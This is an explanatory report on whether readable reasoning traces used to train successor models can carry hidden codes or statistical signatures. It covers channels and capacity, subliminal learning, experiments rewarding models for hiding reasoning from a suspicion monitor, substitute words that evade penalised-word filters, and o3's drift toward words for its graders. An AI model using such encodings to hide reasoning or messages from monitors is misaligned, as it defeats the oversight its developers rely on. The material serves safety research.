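# Hidden encodings in readable reasoning traces used to train successor models

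## How reasoning traces become training data for the next model

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or scratchpad, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. AI developers collect traces in large numbers and train new models on them. Most traces read like ordinary working, in which the model restates the problem, tries some algebra, checks a result and concludes. Researchers want to know whether such text can contain information a reader would not notice, and whether the next model would learn it.

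In this report, the teacher is the model that writes the training text, and the student is the model that learns from it. Distillation means training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. A successor is a model that developers train partly on an earlier model's output.

### Tokens and traces

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list has 250,624 entries in the larger models described in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026). To write, a model scores every entry based on all the text so far and turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1.0 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens more strongly. The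 same question can therefore produce a different trace each time, and many of the differences are between words that mean the same thing.

Reasoning traces "really are just text", as Ronacher (2026) points out in *What Is Reasoning*. The model has learned to emit one special token before its reasoning and another after it, and a parser sends the text between them to a separate stream. Companies with closed models usually hide that stream, but with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the stream is fully visible, so other developers can collect it.

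### What fine-tuning copies

Pretraining produces a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token of web pages, code and books. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Where the examples contain traces, each one consists of a question $x$ followed by a sequence of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that spells out the trace and then the answer. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that make up the network, to reduce the loss

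$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}).$$

Each term is small when the student gives a high probability to the token the teacher wrote. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives the same objective, with the trace and the answer combined in one probability. Developers vary the details but still train the student on the wording of the trace. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a loss that covers the last reply in a conversation together with its trace. *EviScene* (2026), a project on checking the factual accuracy of images, gave reasoning tokens a weight of 1 and tool calls and the final report a weight of 2.

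Suppose that at some point in a proof the student gives "so" a probability of 0.5, "therefore" 0.3 and "hence" 0.1, and the teacher wrote "hence". The loss at that position is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3. Its gradient pushes the score for "hence" up in proportion to 0.9 and pushes the scores for "so" and "therefore" down in proportion to 0.5 and 0.3. Probability given to a synonym does not reduce the loss, and the synonyms the student considered most likely are pushed down the most. The expected loss reaches its minimum only when the student's probabilities match those of the training text at every position, so training still changes a student that follows the argument perfectly but phrases it differently.

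A student model can pick up habits from its teacher's traces that have little to do with the argument, such as length. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, compared two versions of one large NVIDIA model, each fine-tuned on a different teacher's traces. The student of GLM-5.2 averaged 84,244 tokens per attempt, close to its teacher's 85,927. The student of DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 89,626, compared with its teacher's 120,456. The student of the wordier teacher wrote more than the other student, but still much less than its own teacher, so any inheritance was partial.

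The K2 Team found that traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 often mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level that no instruction in the example had set. The habit was visible to anyone who knew to look for it, and it appeared in 9.2% of examples in one snapshot of the data. The team rejected those examples because a student model trained on them would have learned to react to instructions that its user never gave.

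Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the network they can change, which also matters for later experiments. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. *Marathoner* (2026) used it to train a nine-billion-parameter model on 40,820 successful runs by Kimi K3.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the network's matrices. It replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

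### The pipeline behind DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) documents an early case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek twice reused reasoning traces as training data while developing one model. The researchers first trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, a program scored them, and an update made the attempts that beat the group's average more probable and the others less so. The score depended on the final answer and the use of the right tags, with no other constraint on the reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

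For the first reuse, the researchers sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of a few thousand prompts, at temperature 1.0, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of these traces in a conversational, first-person style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers fine-tuned on this small set and ran reinforcement learning again, adding a reward for keeping to one language.

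DeepSeek used the checkpoint from that stage to generate reasoning traces for a much larger round of fine-tuning. It again sampled several responses to each prompt, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the researchers added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other tasks. The full set held 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. That is about 4.3 billion tokens in total, far more than a team of people could read closely. DeepSeek then fine-tuned a model on this set and ran a last stage of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

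*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an outside account by Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), reports that for that larger round DeepSeek went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it instead of continuing from the teacher's checkpoint. If so, the successor received what the teacher had learned only through text. The two models still had a common ancestor, so their weights were probably very similar.

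### Practice in 2026

The order of stages has stayed much the same. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the standard recipe as fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then a further form of distillation. In the work of Ficek and colleagues, most of the improvement came from the traces. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million DeepSeek-V4-Flash traces raised a small model's score on the 2025 informatics olympiad from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points, and reinforcement learning added 1.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning without the traces reached only 24.9% after 30 steps.

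The K2 Team released its data tools along with its models in November 2026, providing the clearest view of a current pipeline. This pipeline departs from the R1 pattern in several ways. The main teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, came from other developers. For the largest model, the team did reinforcement learning first and fine-tuning last, on 330 billion tokens. It used all the trajectories (records of a model's reasoning, actions and results) for the first 280 billion tokens, whether or not the attempt had succeeded, and only correct ones for the last 50 billion. Every example had to pass automatic checks for broken formats, endless loops and leaked instructions. Filtering for correct answers is thus common but not universal. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes only light filtering of the traces for its reasoning models, to remove poor formatting, repetition and unwanted switches of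 language.

Model-written text also enters training long before fine-tuning. The K2 Team used about ten trillion synthetic tokens in pretraining and added agthe trajectories of agents from the next stage onward. DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic text when pretraining DeepSeek-V3-Base, but its researchers noticed that some of the web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A base model may therefore already have been trained on earlier models' outputs.

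In on-policy distillation, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes it, the student writes the text, and more than ten teachers supply their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teachers'. The teachers influence the student through these probabilities, so an inspector who read the text would see the student's own writing. Questions about hidden content in a readable trace concern the older method, in which the student learns from the teacher's text.

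### What a readable trace might carry

A teacher could deliberately hide a message in its trace, for example by making the first letters of successive sentences spell a word. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text is called steganography. The writer and reader must both have the rule that turns features of the text into content, but they do not need similar weights. Two unrelated networks could use the same rule, and so could a person. A student fine-tuned on the trace may learn to reproduce the pattern of letters without having the rule, in which case it would pass the message on without being able to read it.

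A trace might also hold computation that the model itself needs. Every token a model writes becomes input for the tokens after it, so the trace serves as working memory. Encoded reasoning stores some steps in features of the text other than its plain meaning. For example, a model might track whether a count is odd or even by choosing between "so" and "hence" in sentences that never mention the count. The model can use this code later in the same trace, but a successor would have to learn it from the traces and their answers, or start from weights that already respond to the pattern. Similar weights would make the code easier to pick up, but they are not strictly necessary.

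DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language made its performance slightly worse. The form of a trace may therefore affect how well a model reasons, perhaps because mixed-language text helped R1 more than text in one language. But almost any added constraint might reduce accuracy a little, so the result is weak evidence for encoded reasoning.

The remaining possibility is a statistical signature, which involves neither a code nor a reader. Each model uses some words slightly more often than their equivalents, in a pattern that reflects its weights. Fine-tuning pulls the student towards the teacher's pattern, as in the example of "hence". If the student started from nearly the same weights as the teacher, the weight changes that reproduce these word choices may also make it more like the teacher on topics the text doesn't cover. This is the usual explanation of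 subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from text with no apparent connection to that trait. If the student's weights are very different, reproducing the same word choices requires different changes. The student can still pick up visible habits such as length, but there is less reason to expect it to acquire an unrelated trait.

This makes it important how closely the two models are related. DeepSeek-R1 learned from a closely related model. So did the model in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), whose developers fed successful traces from early reinforcement-learning runs back into fine-tuning. The K2 models and the student in *Marathoner* learned from other companies' models, so a signature of this kind should have less effect on them. A message in a code that the student knows or can learn could pass between models whether or not they are closely related.

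### Unfaithful reasoning is a different problem

A trace is unfaithful when it leaves out the real reasons for the answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option B, and the model picks B for that reason but writes a tidy derivation that never mentions the professor. No decoder could recover the professor's influence from that derivation. An investigator would do better to remove the remark from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. With encoded reasoning, the steps that seem to be missing are in the text, in a form the reader does not recognise. A single trace can leave out some of the real reasons and encode others.

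Cleaning a trace by rewording it may destroy a code carried by its word choice, but it does not make an unfaithful derivation faithful. Keeping only traces with correct answers does not solve this either, since option B may well be correct.

Training pipelines can also omit information from reasoning traces. The K2 Team ran some coding tasks with an "advisor", a second model that has access to the reference solution and the hidden tests. When the solving model is about to submit flawed work, the advisor writes a hint in the first person, and the software places it at the start of the solver's next block of reasoning. The saved trajectory leaves out the solution, the tests and the advisor's notes, so a student model trains on a trace in which the solver appears to doubt its own work unprompted.

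## Where hidden content can sit in readable reasoning

A teacher can hide content in a trace only where a different character, word or step would look just as normal, so a defence works only if it acts on those places. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) sort these places into structural, syntactic and semantic channels. Structural channels lie in the formatting and characters, syntactic channels in the choice of words and sentence forms, and semantic channels in the meaning, such as the choice and framing of facts.

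### The three channels in one passage

Here is a short piece of reasoning about how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both, so I subtract 6. The total is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46.

Suppose the teacher has one bit to hide, a 0 or a 1. Each channel offers a way to do it.

| Channel | Text for 0 | Text for 1 |
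|---|---|---|
| Structural | The final sum is part of the paragraph | The final sum has a line of its own |
| Syntactic | "so I subtract 6" | "hence I subtract 6" |
| Semantic | Adds the two counts and subtracts the overlap | Counts the 53 numbers divisible by neither and subtracts them from 99 |

All of these versions reach 46, so a filter for correct answers would keep them all.

Structural channels also include extra spaces, zero-width characters and look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". A person may see no difference on screen, but the model receives different tokens. A short program can convert such characters to a standard form. Removing a syntactic channel takes more work because it requires rewriting the sentences.

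Semantic channels are even harder to remove. In one example from Anwar and colleagues, a model summarises loan applications and passes on each applicant's nationality through how it judges their education and occupation, treating the same facts as strengths for English applicants and weaknesses for Welsh ones. Each summary looks like an ordinary opinion. A rewriter that preserves the meaning also preserves this channel, because the channel is part of the meaning. Anwar and colleagues saw this happen when they tried two paraphrasers on six channels.

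The boundaries between the channels are not sharp. Anwar and colleagues count the choice between "employment" and "job" as syntactic, although a lender might interpret the two words differently. The order of steps is also hard to classify. Counting the multiples of 5 first would not change the facts in the passage, but a rewriter working sentence by sentence would keep the original order.

### How many bits a trace can hold

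A choice between two equally natural wordings can hold one bit. A trace with 100 such choices has $2^{100}$ possible versions, each of which could stand for a different message, so it can hold up to 100 bits, or about twelve letters at eight bits each. A choice among $k$ equally natural options can hold $\log_2 k$ bits. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to begin its answer with one of 18 introductory sentences, each standing for an election year. That choice could hold about 4.2 bits.

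Usually one wording is more likely than the others, and this lowers the capacity. The relevant quantity is the entropy of the choice,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. An even choice between two wordings has an entropy of 1 bit. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and 100 such places hold about 47 bits. At 99% and 1%, they hold about 8.

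A teacher could still encode a full bit in each 90-to-10 choice by using the rarer wording half the time. But the rarer wording would then appear five times as often as usual, and anyone who counted would notice. To keep the usual frequencies, the message has to replace the random draw that the software normally uses to choose the wording, so each choice can carry, on average, only as much information as the entropy of that draw.

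Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics at temperature 1.0. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. If these figures use the natural logarithm, as is usual in machine learning, an even choice between two words has an entropy of 0.693, so roughly one token in five was about as unpredictable as a coin toss, or more so. At the same rate, a trace as long as DeepSeek-R1's average fine-tuning example (5,355 tokens) would have about 1,070 such tokens, which alone could hold around 1,000 bits.

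Roger and Greenblatt measured an older model, Llama2-7B-Chat, and found an average of 783 bits of entropy in its answers to general instructions, which were about 1,270 characters long. This is an upper limit on hidden content, because it counts every way the answers could vary, and using all of it would require a writer and a reader who knew the model's exact probabilities at every position. When Roger and Greenblatt prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow encoding schemes, the messages were only 4 to 30 bits long.

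### One trace and a whole dataset

A signal can be too weak to find in any one trace and still be reliable across a training set. Suppose a set of traces carries a single bit, which slightly tilts one word choice in each trace. If the bit is 1, 55% of the traces use "hence" and 45% use "so". If it is 0, the percentages are reversed. Someone who guesses the bit from one trace will be wrong 45% of the time, but going by the majority lowers the error to about 16% with 101 traces and below 0.1% with 1,001.

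This is because the expected lead of the more common word grows as $0.1n$, where $n$ is the number of traces, while the typical random variation in that lead grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. With 100 traces, both are about 10. With 10,000 traces, the lead is 1,000 and the variation is about 100. Each trace contributes only $1 - H(0.55)$, or about 0.007 bits, so an inspector who reads traces one at a time has almost no evidence to find.

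A student does not need to count words to learn this bias, because training averages over the traces. Over thousands of traces, the pushes towards "hence" and towards "so" largely cancel, leaving a net push towards one of them.

Work on watermarks suggests how little marked data this can take. A watermark is a statistical mark that someone adds to data or to a model's output to recognise it later. *Watermark Basins* (2026) recounts an early computer vision study in which Sablayrolles and colleagues added imperceptible marks to images and detected a trace of them in the trained model even when only 1% of the data was marked. *TextSeal* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning traces and combines many of the student's predictions to test for an inherited bias. Students trained on watermarked traces did about as well on school mathematics problems as students trained on unmarked ones, so a developer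 would not have noticed the watermark from their accuracy.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, compared the effects of single examples and accumulated training, using number sequences from teachers with a hidden instruction, such as to prefer owls. They scored each sequence by how much more probable the hidden instruction made it. This score correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect of one training step on that sequence. They then sorted the sequences into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average score had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.85 with its student's total drift towards the trait. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because averaging within groups itself raises a correlation, but they fit the idea that a signal can be barely detectable in single examples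 yet clear after training on many.

The signal can also lie in the choice of which texts to keep. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* presents a method for selecting examples from an existing dataset so that a model trained on them acquires a chosen behaviour. Some of the resulting models replied in a language that appeared nowhere in the data. The same selected examples also worked on models with different architectures. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes with the same title, explain that each selected example correlates weakly with the target behaviour and that the effects add up. They stress that this is not literal cryptography, since no model encrypts or decrypts a message.

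Those experiments used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which train a model differently from reasoning traces. But developers of reasoning models also choose among texts. If a question has four correct attempts and the developer keeps one, the choice can carry two bits of information without changing any words.

### Why a statistical signature fits no single channel

Suppose a hidden instruction raises a teacher's probability of writing "hence" from 10% to 10.5% (a syntactic shift), makes it slightly less likely to use bullet points (structural), and makes it slightly more likely to check a result on a small example (semantic). The teacher might still write the passage about multiples of 3 and 5 word for word the same with or without the instruction. The signature is the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the instruction, so no single sentence contains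 it, because each sentence is only one sample.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time on new texts, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words at random barely reduced its accuracy, so much of what distinguishes the models is how often they use each word. But accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model reworded or translated the texts, which suggests that the models also differ in content.

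Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested which kinds of evidence identify the model that wrote a text, using one model from each of eight families. They removed the texts' opening and closing words, formatting, capitalization and punctuation, had a model paraphrase the texts, or did both. The table gives their classifiers' accuracy, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

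| Evidence used | Original | Stripped | Paraphrased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, length, punctuation and repetition | 52% | 26% | 48% | 23% |
| Words and letter sequences | 80% | 68% | 68% | 54% |
| Text embedding, a numerical summary of meaning | 66% | 51% | 58% | 42% |
| All of these plus grammar and vocabulary statistics | 81% | 67% | 72% | 56% |

Every type of evidence identified the models better than chance, even after both treatments. The rows correspond only loosely to the three channels. Removing only surface features and a few words at each end lowered the embedding's accuracy, so the embedding must have captured some style as well as meaning. After both treatments, accuracy was 22% to 27% with 50 words of text and about 50% with full responses.

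A pattern that identifies a model does not necessarily pass on a trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers in a teacher's responses, or paraphrasing the responses, destroyed the signal that transferred the trait. Shuffling had hardly any effect on Sun and colleagues' classifier. The pattern that carries a trait may therefore depend more on exact order and context, although Liu and colleagues cite a case in which transfer between copies of the same model survived rewriting. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Schrodi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the tokens accounted for most of the transfer.

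### Mathematics, code and open-ended prose

Writers have less choice of wording in some subjects than in others. *WaterMod* (2025), a paper on watermarking, reports lower token entropy in mathematics and code than in ordinary prose, because calculation and programming syntax often allow only one continuation. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) found a modest difference in the same direction. The temperature that best matched a text was about 1.1 for jokes and 0.9 for code.

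Modarres and colleagues found a much larger difference. Their classifier identified the source of 95% of responses that gave advice or an argument, 88% of creative pieces and 85% of explanations, but only 36% of rewrites of a supplied text, where the prompt fixes most of the content.

Much of a worked mathematical solution consists of ordinary sentences between the formulas, so mathematical reasoning is less tightly constrained than it looks. Roger and Greenblatt measured 521 bits of entropy in 807 characters for answers to mathematics questions, or about 0.65 bits per character, compared with 0.61 for general instructions. The mathematics answers had less total capacity because they were shorter.

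Wang and colleagues found the highest entropy in words such as "however", "thus", "since", "suppose" and "assume". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas were almost fixed. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) likewise found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. Reinforcement learning does not change the high-entropy positions much. Wang and colleagues found that 87% of the highest-entropy positions were the same in a 14-billion-parameter base model and its trained version. A teacher and a successor that share a base model can therefore probably vary their text in much the same places.

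Wang and colleagues regard these words as forks that determine which line of reasoning the model follows. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) only partly supports this view. Most tokens that set a strategy have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens set a strategy, and many of the rest are variations in phrasing. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on what high entropy marks. The disagreement matters for defence because a rewriter can change the phrasing without changing the argument, but would have to solve the problem again to replace the strategy.

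A reasoning trace contains few choices of approach, but each can hold several bits. The passage above adds two counts and subtracts the overlap. The model could also have counted the numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5, or worked in blocks of 15. If these three approaches were equally likely, the choice would hold 1.6 bits. If the model started with one of them 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the choice would hold less than 0.6 bits. Harder problems leave more room, because the model may try several approaches before one works. Four approaches can come in 24 different orders, so their order can hold up to 4.6 bits.

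Code offers similar choices in variable names, comments and the order of independent steps. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a rewriter may need to understand a whole codebase to know whether it can safely swap two function calls. In open-ended prose, the writer also chooses the examples, and a weaker model may be unable to replace them with others that work as well.

*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) gives direct evidence that solution strategy can carry a mark. The student models received no text from the teacher and learned only from numerical scores for their own answers, yet they acquired a detectable watermark in the strategies they used.

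## Whether models write encoded reasoning

A trace of ordinary length may have room for around 1,000 hidden bits. To reason with them, a model would have to encode a step, read it back and compute the next one, while producing text that looks like normal reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that nobody has yet observed this in a production model. Developers may put too little pressure on the wording of traces for it to arise, models may have too little control over what they write there, or the skill may be hard to learn. The paper's experiments measure how hard it is to learn.

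### Messages, open ciphers and hidden reasoning

Suppose a model tracks a bit that starts at 0. After the instructions flip, keep, flip, flip, the bit's successive values are 1, 1, 0, 1. Schulz and colleagues compare three things the model might do with these values.

In messaging, the prompt supplies the four values and the model only has to hide them in an answer about something else. In an open cipher, which the paper calls encoded reasoning, the model works out the values itself and writes "overshadow overshadow disclaim overshadow". A reader would notice this but couldn't follow it. In hidden reasoning, the model works out the values while answering an unrelated question and records each one in that answer's form.

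The researchers turned off the models' separate reasoning stream, so the models could only do their working in the visible answer. Each answer ended with a line giving the result of the hidden problem. Software removed that line, and GPT-5-mini then rated how suspicious the rest looked on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini had no description of the code. It could have decoded most of the schemes directly if it had, so a low score means only that the text looked normal to a reader who did not know the code.

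A model can reach a correct result by calculating silently instead of using its code, so the researchers compared each model with its own accuracy when it answered immediately, without written working. They also used a harder problem, in which a ball sits under one of five cups and the model tracks it through a series of moves. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, can add a list of numbers modulo 2 or 3 in parallel without writing anything down. But under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, it cannot track the ball through a long enough series of moves this way, so at some length it has to write the ball's position into the text.

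### Prompting and reinforcement learning

Several of eight leading models could hide a given message well when given only a description of a code and two worked examples. Gemini 3.5 Flash encoded 87% of the values correctly, with an average suspicion score of 1.2. When the models had to work out the values themselves, they got the first few right and did no better than chance on the rest. On the cup problem, no model was more accurate with hidden reasoning than with no working at all. Even the open cipher helped only GPT-5.5, so reasoning in an unfamiliar cipher is also difficult for most models without training.

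For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Apart from a small bonus for correct format, each answer earned its encoding accuracy multiplied by a discount

$$d = 1 - 0.1\,(s - 1),$$

where $s$ is the suspicion score. An accurate but obvious encoding ($s = 10$) earned a tenth as much as an accurate one that looked normal ($s = 1$). The model learned the open cipher almost immediately, with no discount because there was nothing to conceal, and messaging within about 100 steps. Its hidden reasoning reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, when guessing would give 50%. Only the first value was reliably right.

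The codes may not have suited the model, so the researchers also let it invent its own. It reached 98% with an open cipher and 99% with messages, but never more than 59% with hidden reasoning.

### Fine-tuning on encoded examples

A successor learns from traces by imitation, so the most relevant experiment is Schulz and colleagues' fine-tuning of six models on correctly encoded text. A program wrote the encodings into ordinary answers. The table gives the number of steps each model needed to encode 95% of the values correctly in new examples. "Not by" marks runs that ended before the model reached 95%.

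| Model | Messages, sums modulo 3 | Hidden reasoning, sums modulo 3 | Messages, cups | Hidden reasoning, cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
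| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | – | – |

All the models learned the open cipher within 200 steps. When a model learned hidden reasoning at all, it took 2.4 to 20 times as long as it did to learn messaging.

Each training step used 16 examples, so Qwen needed about 163,000 examples (counting any repeats) to learn hidden reasoning with sums, and Inkling-Small needed about 48,000. DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set had about 805,000. A set of that size could in principle teach a successor to reason in a hidden code, but only if a substantial share of its traces used the same code correctly. Ordinary distillation would probably be less efficient, because developers usually apply the training loss to the whole trace, while Schulz and colleagues applied it only to the opening of each answer, which carried the hidden values. However, a successor with nearly the same weights as its teacher might need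 fewer examples than these models did.

Progress was also sudden. Qwen first got a full sequence of nine sums right at step 4,300. Its accuracy on full sequences was still below 10% at about step 9,500, then passed 90% within roughly 900 more steps. A developer who tested a successor early in training could easily conclude that it had not learned the code.

To test whether the trained models relied on the values they had encoded, the researchers changed one recorded value and let the model continue. In Qwen's sums, an error in the first value carried into only 2.5% of the later values, while an error introduced after the fourth value carried into 80% to 95%. Qwen could evidently redo about three or four steps without writing them out and depended on the code after that. Nemotron-3-Super, with the same training, returned to the true values more often (43%) than it followed the error (28%).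 A trace can therefore contain a correct hidden record that the model hardly uses.

### A task full of arbitrary choices

Hidden reasoning was much easier on the knapsack problem, in which a model looks for the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. The researchers asked the model for a series of random attempts followed by the best one. Nothing in the problem determines which attempts to make, so the model can use each one to record a hidden value.

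GPT-5.5 wrote encoded reasoning from the prompt alone. It tracked a bit correctly through 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote no working. The other eight models in that test failed. Reinforcement learning brought the smaller Qwen model to 100% encoding accuracy in about 20 training steps.

In a more realistic version, the researchers rewarded only the final answer and how normal the text looked. The small Qwen model learned nothing in 40 training steps. A larger one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, reached 100% by step 30 and filled in the hidden steps correctly, although it wasn't rewarded for them. But the prompt had described the code, so the model didn't have to invent one. Its suspicion score was also still around 4 when training stopped, above the researchers' limit of 3 for an inconspicuous answer.

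Schulz and colleagues suggest that the task is difficult because the network must do so much at once. For each token that carries a hidden value, it has to read the previous value, compute the next, encode it and also continue a sensible answer. Random knapsack attempts have no sensible continuation to find, so the network has less to do. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results. If it is right, hidden reasoning is more likely in code and the records of AI agents than in a mathematical derivation, because they contain many arbitrary choices. Developers already train on large numbers of agents' records.

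The study also does not fully rule out hidden reasoning in ordinary text. The codes it prescribed for ordinary answers used formatting and inserted interjections, because a program had to be able to apply them to any text. Codes based on synonyms or sentence structure could appear only when a model designed its own. The study prompted the strongest models but did not train them. Training a frontier model might give a different result, since GPT-5.5 and the larger Qwen model both succeeded where weaker models failed. However, Inkling, the largest model in the fine-tuning tests, showed no advantage in its 2,000 steps.

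### Substitutes for penalised words

Models learn open ciphers easily, and ordinary training pressure can produce them without anyone supplying a code. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues rewarded small models for correct answers and penalised them for using certain words or symbols in their traces. When they banned the asterisk in multiplication problems, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote "times" instead. When they banned that and several other words, it switched to a raised dot. When they banned about 70 symbols and synonyms, it used a Unicode character that looks almost the same as an asterisk.

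Those substitutes have an obvious meaning. In another task, the model had to say which side of a coin was up after a series of flips, and the researchers penalised "Heads", "Tails" and their abbreviations. In the successful run the model wrote "R" and "L" instead, and earlier runs had produced other pairs of letters. The model found a working code within six hours of training in only one of the three final runs.

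Skaf and colleagues also showed that the model used the letters to reach its answers. It normally answered 98% of the questions correctly. When they started its trace with a label and a fixed "R" or "L", regardless of the coin's true state, accuracy fell to 56% or 55%, close to guessing. When they started it with the label alone, accuracy stayed at 98%.

In a third experiment, a model answered questions about what characters in short stories knew and believed, and was penalized for naming certain characters. It began to use nicknames and other stand-ins. It also did this for names that had never appeared in training, so it had learned a general way of avoiding names, not just a list of replacements.

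The monitor in these experiments searched only for forbidden strings. A person reading a trace about coin flips would soon guess what "R" and "L" meant. Schulz and colleagues therefore class the result as an open cipher, although Skaf and colleagues called it steganographic. The finding still matters for training data because a developer who removes traces with forbidden words would keep the ones with substitutes. All the models that Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned learned an open cipher within 200 steps, so a successor would probably pick up such substitutes quickly.

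Later work has undercut another result from 2025. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, Zolkowski and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to track a direction through several turns while hiding the steps in an unrelated text. It answered correctly about 75.6% of the time with a code based on the first letters of sentences, and 72.1% of the time without a code. They took this as an early sign of encoded reasoning.

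OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. Two of them improved with the first-letter code, by 12.1 and 8.5 percentage points. But the instructions for the code also explained the tracking problem more fully than the comparison prompt did. Once both prompts contained the same explanation, the gains shrank to 4.7 and 4.4 points. A larger repeat confirmed a gain of about this size.

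However, the code did not cause this. When the researchers decoded the texts, they recovered the correct direction less often than chance, and answers with better encoding were no more likely to be right. Schulz and colleagues think the instruction may have helped by making the models work through the problem step by step. The early evidence still shows that models could hide messages, but the best example of hidden reasoning from a prompt alone is now GPT-5.5's result on the knapsack problem.

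### Odd vocabulary in o3's traces

Strange wording also appears in models whose developer intended to put no pressure on their traces. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers examined versions of the o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Some of o3's more garbled reasoning contained words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" where they made little sense. In one trace, "(makes illusions)" interrupts a sentence about the reward for the conversation. Schulz and colleagues took the words of their open cipher from this vocabulary.

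These words are easy to find because they are far more common in the traces than in general web text. Ordinary words that had changed their meaning were much harder for the researchers to find. As training went on, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it. The researchers had to read extensively by hand to spot this. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, loosely for things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment.

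The odd words may be a harmless by-product of training. The kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing to the answer. Such words can become more common this way, especially when training does not reward readable prose. Conspicuous words like "overshadows" would also be a poor choice for hiding anything.

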